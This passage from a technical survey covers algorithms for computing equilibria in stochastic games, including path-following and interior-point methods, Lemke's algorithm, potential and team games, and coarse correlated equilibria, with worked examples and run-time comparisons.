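Here Q_i(s, a) is the action value from the SG-SP conditions, and λ ≥ 0 is the players' precision. At λ = 0, players choose every action with equal probability, so the values solve a system of linear equations. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen prove that a path leads from this solution to a stationary equilibrium as λ goes to infinity.

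The formula also shows how close the players are to equilibrium along the path. With at most m actions per state, a player's logit choice is worth at most (ln m)/λ less than the best action, so no player can gain more than (ln m)/(λ(1 − γ)) by deviating.

The path need not move steadily towards higher λ. Suppose four players can each join a project at a cost of 1, and a player who joins gets 9 if the other three do too. If each joins with probability q, joining is worth 9q³ − 1 more than staying out. A given q above 1/2 is then a logit equilibrium at precision λ = ln(q/(1 − q)) / (9q³ − 1):

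| Probability of joining | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision λ | 0 | 0.430 | 0.406 | 0.382 | 0.395 | 0.594 |

Along the path, λ rises to 0.430, falls to 0.382 and rises from then on. It falls because the players encourage each other to join. Past q = 0.6, joining becomes attractive so quickly as q rises that a higher q is consistent with lower precision. A program that only raised λ would lose the path at λ = 0.430, where the nearest remaining solution is at q = 0.94.

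Path-following programs therefore measure progress by the distance travelled along the curve and let λ or t move in either direction. Gambit, a collection of game theory programs, does this for one-shot games and game trees by alternating between two steps. A predictor step moves a short way along the tangent, and a corrector step uses Newton's method to return to the curve. Newton's method works well because the previous point is a good first guess.

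The starting point determines which equilibrium the path reaches, and the players might prefer a different one. sGameSolver, a publicly available program for stochastic games, includes this method, and its guide *Computing QRE for multiple lambdas* uses a stag hunt as an example. Two hunters get 10 each if both hunt the stag and 5 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 8. Against a partner who chooses at random, hunting the stag yields 5.5 on average and hunting hares yields 6.5, so the path leads to both hunting hares.

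At the lake, fishing heavily half the time is already an equilibrium, so the path can stay there as λ grows. If the payoff from heavy fishing were 3.01 instead of 3, the path would lead to both fishing heavily, and if it were 2.99, the path would lead to both fishing lightly.

### Keeping every action in use

A third approach adds a logarithmic term to the payoffs that becomes infinitely bad as any action's probability approaches zero. Dang, Herings and Li (2022), in *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, let t run from 1 down to 0. In each state, player i maximises

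(1 − t) Σ_a π_i(a | s) Q_i(s, a) + t² Σ_a x_i(a | s) ln π_i(a | s),

where x is any starting profile that gives every action positive probability. At t = 1 only the logarithms remain, and the unique solution is x itself, so there are no MDPs to solve first. In between, the solution satisfies

π_i(a | s) = t² x_i(a | s) / [ v_i(s) − (1 − t) Q_i(s, a) ].

The denominator is the action's slack. In an exact equilibrium, the action's probability times its slack is zero. Along the path, this product is t² x_i(a | s), so both factors stay positive until t reaches 0, and the path has no kinks. For example, at t = 0.01, an action that started with probability 1/2 and is worse than the best one by 1 still has a probability of about 0.00005.

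Dang and colleagues also prove that the method works for every stochastic game, not just almost every one, if a small random term is added to the payoffs along the path. The term is zero at both ends of the path, so the path still ends at an equilibrium of the original game. In their experiments, the method always converged without the term.

*The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure* (Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023) combines the logarithms with Herings and Peeters' changing beliefs. This method is also guaranteed to converge for all games, and users can still search for several equilibria by varying the prior.

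### Game sizes, run times and failures

All three teams tested their methods on randomly generated games:

| Method | Players | States | Actions per player and state | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herings and Peeters | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.26 seconds |
| Dang and colleagues | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Dang and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 5 | 29 minutes |
| Dang and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7.7 hours |
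| Eibelshäuser and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 8 | 53 seconds |
| Eibelshäuser and colleagues | 2 | 800 | 2 | 49 minutes |
| Eibelshäuser and colleagues | 5 | 200 | 2 | 6.7 hours |

The two teams used different software, computers and random games, so their methods alone don't explain the gap between 7.7 hours and 53 seconds for games of the same size. In a direct comparison, Dang and colleagues found that their method was 3 to 13 times as fast as a version of Herings and Peeters' procedure.

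The number of players affects the size of the problem most. With eight actions each, five players have 32,768 joint actions in every state, and each player has a reward for each joint action. Dang and colleagues tried 16 problem sizes with five players, and six exceeded their time limit of 30,000 seconds.

Herings and Peeters used five priors for each of five games and found an average of 1.6 different equilibria per game. Eibelshäuser and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of their runs failed at first with the default path-following settings.

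Dang and colleagues also tested PATH, a widely used solver that applies a form of Newton's method directly to the equilibrium conditions. They used games with two states and five actions, ten for each number of players. PATH solved nine of the two-player games, eight of the three-player games, six of the four-player games and four of the five-player games, while the interior-point method solved all 40. PATH was faster when it succeeded. On the five-player games it solved, it took 11 to 41 seconds, compared with 43 to 68 seconds for the interior-point method.

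### Complementarity problems and Lemke's algorithm

For some classes of games, the path consists of straight segments, and an algorithm can follow it exactly. The equilibrium conditions then form a linear complementarity problem, in which a matrix M and a vector q are given and the task is to find z and w with

w = q + Mz, z ≥ 0, w ≥ 0 and z_k w_k = 0 for every k.

Suppose a single decision maker, Ada, can sell a fish now for 1 or keep it until next season, when she can sell it for 2 or smoke it and get 2.5. Her discount factor is 0.8. In each of the two states, let z be the fish's value minus its sale price, and w its value minus the value of the other action. Neither can be negative, and one of them must be zero because Ada takes the better action.

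Lemke's algorithm adds the same number f to every w. In this example, f acts as a fee for keeping or smoking the fish. The algorithm starts with a fee so high that Ada always sells at once, and then lowers it:

| Fee f | Ada's best plan | Value of the fish now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | sell now | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | keep it, then sell | 1.6 − f |
| 0 to 0.5 | keep it, then smoke it | 2 − 1.8f |

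At each corner of the path, one member of a pair reaches zero and the other begins to grow. The algorithm computes the next segment by solving linear equations, a step called a pivot. When the fee reaches zero, the plan is optimal for the original problem. In a game, the fee may rise again on some segments, just as t can fall in the other methods. For some matrices M, the path goes to infinity before the fee reaches zero, so the algorithm is guaranteed to succeed only if M meets certain conditions.

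In a two-player one-shot game, each action's slack is linear in the opponent's probabilities, which is why Lemke and Howson's algorithm works. In a stochastic game, the slack also includes products of the opponent's probabilities and the player's unknown continuation values, so the problem is usually nonlinear even with two players.

The problem also can't be made linear by a change of notation if its only equilibrium is irrational. Each pivot solves linear equations with rational coefficients, so a pivoting algorithm can only end at a rational solution. It therefore can't solve the matching game with value (√17 − 3)/2 or the three-player game in which each player passes with probability 8 − 2√14. The other path-following methods can handle such games because they only compute approximations.

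The two-player games with a single controller and the zero-sum games with switching control described earlier have rational equilibria and reduce to linear complementarity problems. Another class is zero-sum games in which the rewards and transition probabilities are each the sum of a part that depends on Ada's action and a part that depends on Ben's. *More on homotopy continuation method and discounted zero-sum stochastic game* (Dutta and Das, 2022) gives conditions under which Lemke's algorithm works for this class. One condition is that each of Ben's actions contributes some probability of staying in the current state.

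In 2025, Hansen and Nie proved that solving two-player general-sum turn-based games is in PPAD, which implies that Lemke's algorithm can solve them in principle. Using the algorithm requires first converting the game into the piecewise-linear update described earlier, then converting that update into a complementarity problem.

### Comparison with the nonlinear program

Descent on the nonlinear program can get stuck in the two-player project game. But under Herings and Peeters' method, both players join at every point on the path from t = 0 to t = 1, whatever the prior. The program's error bound can still be used to check the result of any method.

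Neither approach lists all the equilibria. A solver for the nonlinear program may find any of them, depending on its starting point and step sizes. The prior or starting profile determines which equilibrium a path-following method reaches, so economists can justify the choice and reproduce it. Running the method from many priors may reveal more equilibria, but it can still miss those joined in pairs by other paths.

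Both approaches must store every state's probabilities and values, which limits the size of the games they can handle. The two-player game with 800 states has 4,800 unknowns. Prasad and Bhatnagar's descent method solved a grid problem with about twice as many, and ON-SGSP handled far more states, but neither method has a valid guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

### Long paths in theory and short ones in practice

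The convergence theorems guarantee that the path ends but don't limit its length. In Herings and Peeters' version with kinks, the equations for the path may change whenever the set of actions in use changes. With five players, five states and eight actions per player in each state, there are 255²⁵, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sets of actions in use, and the path can visit some of them more than once. Dang and colleagues can bound the work in each step of their method but not the number of steps.

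In 2004, Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed one-shot two-player games in which the Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a path of exponentially many steps from every starting point. Requiring the equilibrium at the end of a particular path also makes the problem harder. Finding an arbitrary equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete, but Paul Goldberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Savani proved in 2011 that finding the one that Harsanyi and Selten's procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP.

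In Eibelshäuser and colleagues' random two-player games with two actions, the average time rose from 34 seconds for 200 states to about 5 minutes for 400 and 49 minutes for 800, so each doubling multiplied the time by nine or ten. Solving the linear equations for one step by standard elimination takes about eight times as long when the number of unknowns doubles, so most of the increase probably comes from slower steps rather than more steps. This is good evidence for random games of these sizes, but the hard games in these proofs have carefully arranged payoffs, and a game that encodes a circuit could still have a path too long for any computer to follow.

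## General-sum games and weaker equilibria that can be computed

The hardness proofs for stationary equilibria rely on freely chosen rewards and on strategies that ignore the round number. Polynomial-time methods become possible if we restrict the rewards or accept a weaker equilibrium in which players use the round number and a shared random signal.

### Common payoffs

If all players always receive the same reward, a central planner can treat the game as an MDP whose actions are the joint actions. Value iteration works again because the update takes a maximum, so a small change in the estimated values cannot make the updated values jump. The planner's optimal strategy is also a stationary equilibrium, since no change of strategy can raise the common payoff. Computing it exactly takes time polynomial in the numbers of states and joint actions, but 20 players with two actions each have more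 than a million joint actions.

Players who decide separately can still miss the optimum. Garrido-Merchán points out that the MDP preserves the best value but not the information about which of several optimal joint actions each player will pick. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game of 1998 shows the problem. Both players receive the amount in the table, here with a penalty of 50:

| | First | Second | Third |
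|---|---|---|---|
| First | −50 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 10 | 0 | −50 |

Ada may plan to play First while Ben plays Third, and Ben may plan the reverse. Each plan is worth 10, but if both players follow their own plans, both play First and each loses 50.

Learning by trial and error leads the players to a safer but still poor outcome. Against a partner who chooses at random, First and Third each average −13.3 and Second averages 0.67, so both players move to Second. They then get 2 each and stay there, because a player who switches alone gets 0. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), which uses this game as a test, notes that larger penalties make the optimum harder to find.

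Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has only one best outcome, so ties aren't the problem:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Second | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Third | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Against random play, Ada prefers First and Ben prefers Third, and that pair of actions pays 5. Best responses then raise the payoff to 6 and then to 7, where both play Second and neither gains by switching alone, so they never reach 11. A common remedy in reinforcement learning is to train the players with a shared value estimate that depends on everyone's actions. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in this game the remedy leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so it doesn't make cooperation easier to learn.

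### Potential games

In a Markov potential game the players can have different rewards, but a single function Φ tracks what each of them gains by deviating. For every player i, starting state s and pair of strategies π_i and π_i′,

v_i(s; π_i′, π_−i) − v_i(s; π_i, π_−i) = Φ(s; π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(s; π_i, π_−i).

Best responses can't cycle in such a game, because each profitable switch raises Φ. If every player follows the gradient of their own payoff, together they perform gradient ascent on Φ.

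Descent on the nonlinear program got stuck in the game with the project, but this game has a potential, Φ = x + y + 2xy, where x is the probability that Ada joins and y is the probability that Ben joins. Φ increases with both x and y everywhere, so gradient ascent from any starting point reaches the equilibrium in which both join.

If every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, climbing Φ can stop only at an equilibrium. With the others' strategies fixed, player i faces an MDP. The slope of i's payoff with respect to the probability of an action in a state is the action's value there multiplied by the discounted number of visits to that state. Every state is visited, so if some action is better than the current strategy in any state, shifting a little probability to it raises i's payoff. A strategy that no small change improves is therefore a best response. Barakat,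 Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) prove this in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* for a wider class of games, in which payoffs need not be sums of rewards.

When such games have a potential, their method finds an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε², provided the players know their exact gradients. If they must estimate the gradients, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴ with a simulator and 1/ε⁵ from ordinary play. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied policy gradients for ordinary Markov potential games in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) shows that the number of steps grows only linearly with the number of players. It also shows that every strict equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone does worse, is a local maximum of the potential, including bad equilibria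 such as both players choosing Second in the penalty game.

One objection is that a potential is hard to recognise, because checking each state separately isn't enough. In the token game only one player acts in each state, so each stage game has a potential, namely that player's own payoff. But the whole game has no potential, because the best responses cycle through all four pairs of pure strategies, and a potential would have to rise at every step of the cycle, which is impossible.

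Approximate potentials weaken the requirement. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies games in which the change in Φ may differ from a player's gain by up to α. At a maximum of Φ, no player can gain more than α by changing policy alone. Solving one MDP per player also shows how close any proposed profile is to an equilibrium, so the result can be checked without verifying the potential condition.

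### A turn-based class with a hidden potential

The lake game has no exact potential, but it acquires one if we take logarithms. If Ada and Ben fish heavily with probabilities x and y, a full lake is worth

(2 + x)/D to Ada and (2 + y)/D to Ben, where D = 0.2 + 2(x + y)/15.

Each numerator depends only on that player's own strategy, and the denominator is the same for both, so when one player deviates, that player's payoff changes by the same factor as (2 + x)(2 + y)/D. This expression equals 20 when both fish lightly, 18 when only one fishes heavily and 19.3 when both do. Either player can raise it from 18 by switching, which is why the best responses settled when the players took turns.

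Jin and colleagues found the same structure in a class of turn-based games with any number of players. Each player controls one state and earns rewards only there, and all of that player's rewards have the same sign. Under a profile π, player i's payoff from that state is

v_i = r_i(π_i) E_i(π_−i) / D(π),

where D is the determinant of the matrix I − γP for the transitions under π, and E_i doesn't depend on i's own strategy. With positive rewards, log( Π_i r_i(π_i) / D(π) ) is a potential for the logarithms of the payoffs.

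Such a game always has an equilibrium in pure strategies, and approximate best responses find an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε. Suppose that rewards are at most 1 and a player switches strategies only for a gain of at least ε. No payoff exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so each switch multiplies the player's payoff by at least 1 + ε(1 − γ). Each switch therefore raises the potential by at least the logarithm of that factor, which can happen only a limited number of times.

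If transitions are also deterministic and a player's reward doesn't depend on the action, Jin and colleagues find an exact equilibrium with a graph algorithm. Players with positive rewards look for the shortest cycle back to their own state, and players with negative rewards try to stay away from theirs for as long as possible.

Both conditions on the rewards matter. The token game violates only the first, because Ada earns 3 when Ben keeps the token in his state, and the game has no pure equilibrium. Without the first condition, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. If the rewards in a player's own state can be both positive and negative, even deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard. Jin and colleagues leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is easy to find in that case.

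### A team against one adversary

Suppose Ada and Cleo form a team against Ben. Ada and Cleo each pick heads or tails, and Ben guesses. The team wins 1 from Ben if their picks match and he guesses wrong.

If Ada and Cleo could toss one coin together, they would win half the time. If they must randomise separately, the most they can guarantee is winning a quarter of the time, by each tossing their own coin. There is also an equilibrium in which both always pick heads, Ben always guesses heads, and the team never wins. Neither teammate can gain by switching alone, because their choices would no longer match. So equilibria can have different values, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game.

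The team tries to raise the payoff it can guarantee, which is a function of its members' strategies. This function has kinks where Ben's best reply changes, so the methods work with a smoothed version. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) shows that in one-shot games the team can stop at any point where the smoothed function is nearly flat, even if it isn't the highest point, because a linear program can then find a strategy for Ben that completes an approximate equilibrium. "Always heads" is such a point, because if Ada and Cleo play tails with small probabilities a and b, their guarantee rises only from 0 to ab.

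*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022) gives the first algorithm for games with many states. The algorithm finds a stationary ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the parameters of the game and in 1/ε. The result covers ordinary zero-sum games, where the team has one member, and games with common payoffs, where the adversary has no choices.

A running time that depends on the number of digits of ε would be much better, but it is unlikely. The 2023 paper proves that even the one-shot problem is complete for CLS, the class of problems that are in both PPAD and the local search class PLS. Since the problem is easy for moderate values of ε, the hardness must come from very small ones.

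### Networks of zero-sum interactions

In a polymatrix game, each player plays a two-player game with every neighbour in a network and must use the same action in all of them. The polymatrix game is zero-sum if all players' payoffs always sum to zero, even if the individual two-player games are not zero-sum.

With one state, these games are easy because the players' individual action frequencies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. Let x_i be the frequencies with which player i uses each action in a coarse correlated equilibrium. A player's payoff from a fixed action is a sum over neighbours, so it depends on each neighbour's frequencies but not on how the neighbours' actions are correlated. In the coarse correlated equilibrium, every player gets at least the payoff of their best fixed action. If the players instead draw their actions independently from x_1, x_2 and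 so on, every player gets at most that payoff. The players' payoffs sum to zero in both cases, so each player gets exactly the payoff of their best fixed action, and no player can gain by deviating from the independent strategies.

With more than one state, the transitions must split up as the rewards do. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) uses a definition in which chance first picks a player who is connected to everyone else, and that player's action alone then determines the probabilities of the next state. Without such a condition, the continuation values could depend on combinations of three or more players' actions, and the stage games would then no longer be polymatrix games.

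If the players know when the game will end, backward induction produces a Nash equilibrium. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves that correlated equilibria reduce to Nash equilibria when one player controls the transitions in each state. Linear programming duality gives a proof for one state, but it doesn't apply to many states because the program is nonlinear. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) covers more general transitions and gives methods based on value iteration, one of which needs a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε.

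Ma's algorithm updates all the players' strategies directly. With N players, H rounds and at most A actions each, it reaches an ε-equilibrium after about

N²H³ log A / ε

updates, up to logarithmic factors. The last strategies it computes form the equilibrium, so there is no need to average over earlier ones. But in every update the players use the full model and each other's current strategies.

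Stationary equilibria remain PPAD-hard to find in three-player polymatrix stochastic games, even when the payoffs sum to zero. Any two-player turn-based game can be converted into such a game by adding a third player who makes no decisions and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero. The new game is polymatrix because only one player acts in each state, so each reward depends on a single action. It has the same stationary equilibria as the original game, so finding them is at least as hard.

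### Coarse correlated equilibrium in one state

Instead of restricting the rewards, we can settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, from which no player gains by committing to an action in advance. In a one-shot game with payoffs u_i, this condition on the distribution σ over joint actions is

Σ_a σ(a) [ u_i(a) − u_i(b, a_−i) ] ≥ 0 for every player i and action b.

These constraints are linear in σ, so linear programming can find a solution. In a Nash equilibrium, σ must also be a product of separate distributions, one per player, which makes the problem nonlinear.

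The average of two solutions is now also a solution. In the earlier game where Ada prefers to match on First and Ben on Second, independent coin tosses give each player an average of only 0.75 per round. If they use one shared coin to choose between the two pure equilibria, each averages 1.5. A player who commits to one action in advance while the other follows the coin averages at most 1, so the shared coin gives a coarse correlated equilibrium.

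### Giving up stationarity

Computing stationary coarse correlated equilibria is PPAD-hard, so linear programming alone doesn't make them easy to find. In a stationary rule, the distribution in each state depends on the continuation values, which depend on the distributions in all the states. If the rule may change from round to round, backward induction removes this circularity by solving one linear program per state in each round.

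For payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Daskalakis and colleagues cut the game off after

H = log(1/ε)/(1 − γ)

rounds, because later rewards can change a payoff by only about ε. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 461 rounds, or 46,100 linear programs for a game with 100 states. Halving ε adds only about 69 rounds.

Learning such an equilibrium from play is harder, because the players must first discover how to reach each state. Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm, SPoCMAR, keeps a list of strategies that reach the states found so far. It works backwards from the last round, and in each state every player runs a no-regret algorithm that considers only that player's own actions. If no player could have done much better with a fixed action, the record of joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. To encourage exploration, SPoCMAR assigns the highest possible reward to states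 that the players have rarely reached. It stops when its current strategies don't reach any new state often enough.

With S states and at most A actions per player, it needs about

S³A / ( (1 − γ)¹⁰ ε³ )

episodes of play, up to logarithmic factors. The formula contains the largest number of actions of any one player rather than the number of joint actions, so the cost doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players. But raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by ten billion.

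Whether the rule may depend on more than the current state matters even when one player controls every transition. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, prove that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in that case, with two players and two actions each. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs does not use turn-based games, where such equilibria are Nash equilibria.

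Finding a coarse correlated equilibrium becomes easy if a single random draw before the first round selects a stationary strategy for each player. The controller's strategy alone determines how often play visits each state, so the other player's payoff is linear in that player's own action probabilities. The controller's payoff is linear in the discounted numbers of visits. The average play of standard no-regret methods is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. The initial draw links the players' actions in different states, which a separate draw in every round can't do.

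### What the recent convergence rates count

Recent papers measure the work in different units, so their rates are not directly comparable:

| | Growth with ε | What it counts | Shared random signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | 1/ε³ | Episodes of play | During and after learning |
| Yorulmaz and Basar | (1/ε) log(1/ε) | Updates with exact expected payoffs | After learning |
| Yorulmaz and colleagues | (1/ε)^(H + 1/3) | Episodes, each followed by exact expected payoffs | None during learning |

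The second row comes from Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*. After T updates, the most a player can gain by deviating shrinks in proportion to log T/T. The best earlier rate was (log T)⁵/T. In each update, every player learns the exact expected payoff of each action in every state and round, so T does not count samples.

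The constants are also large. Yorulmaz and Basar tested the method on games with two players, two states, two actions and two rounds. For games of that size, their theorem guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after about 1.5 billion updates. In all nine test games, the gap shrank at the predicted rate.

The third row covers players who share no random numbers and never see each other's strategies. The exponent grows with the horizon, so with ten rounds, halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by about 1,290. In discounted games the required horizon grows only with log(1/ε), which makes the total quasi-polynomial for a fixed γ. Yorulmaz and colleagues also have a version that estimates payoffs from play, which works if exploration reaches every state often enough.

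They give evidence that such players can't do much better. The players' equilibrium is a mixture of the strategy profiles from the episodes, and in each profile the players randomise independently. Assuming that PPAD problems take nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an accurate equilibrium that mixes only polynomially many such profiles. Backward induction avoids this limit because it makes a new correlated draw in every state and round, so its solution could need exponentially many profiles if written as a mixture of independent ones.

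### The shared signal and implausible play

Shoham and colleagues' objection to correlated-Q, that there may be nobody to send the signal, also applies here. Learning partly answers it, because the record of the players' independent play can form the equilibrium without anyone sending a signal. To use the equilibrium afterwards, the players must all pick the same entry from that record, which computer programs can do by using the same seed for their random number generators.

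But every player can use a public seed to work out what the others will do. In the game of chicken, a driver who learns that both are supposed to swerve does better by going straight. The seed is enough only if the players are committed to following it, as programs from a single designer can be. Rivals would need a referee who gives each of them private instructions.

Coarse correlated equilibria can also include actions that no sensible player would choose. Suppose two players get 10 each if they both go left or both go right, and nothing otherwise. Each can also go left slowly, which only lowers that player's payoff by 1, so going left at normal speed is always better than going left slowly. If a referee tells both players to go left slowly half the time and right the other half, each gets 9.5 on average by following the instructions. A player who committed to one direction before hearing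 the instruction would match the other player only half the time and get at most 5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. However, a player who is told to go left slowly would gain 1 by going left at normal speed instead.

A correlated equilibrium rules this out, because it requires that players can't gain by deviating even after hearing their instructions. Linear programming and backward induction can find one in the same way. Learning one takes more updates than learning a coarse one when players have many actions. In the best bounds that Yorulmaz and Basar list, the gap grows with the number of actions A as A^2.5 for correlated equilibria and as (log A)² for coarse ones. For 100 actions, those factors are 100,000 and about 21.
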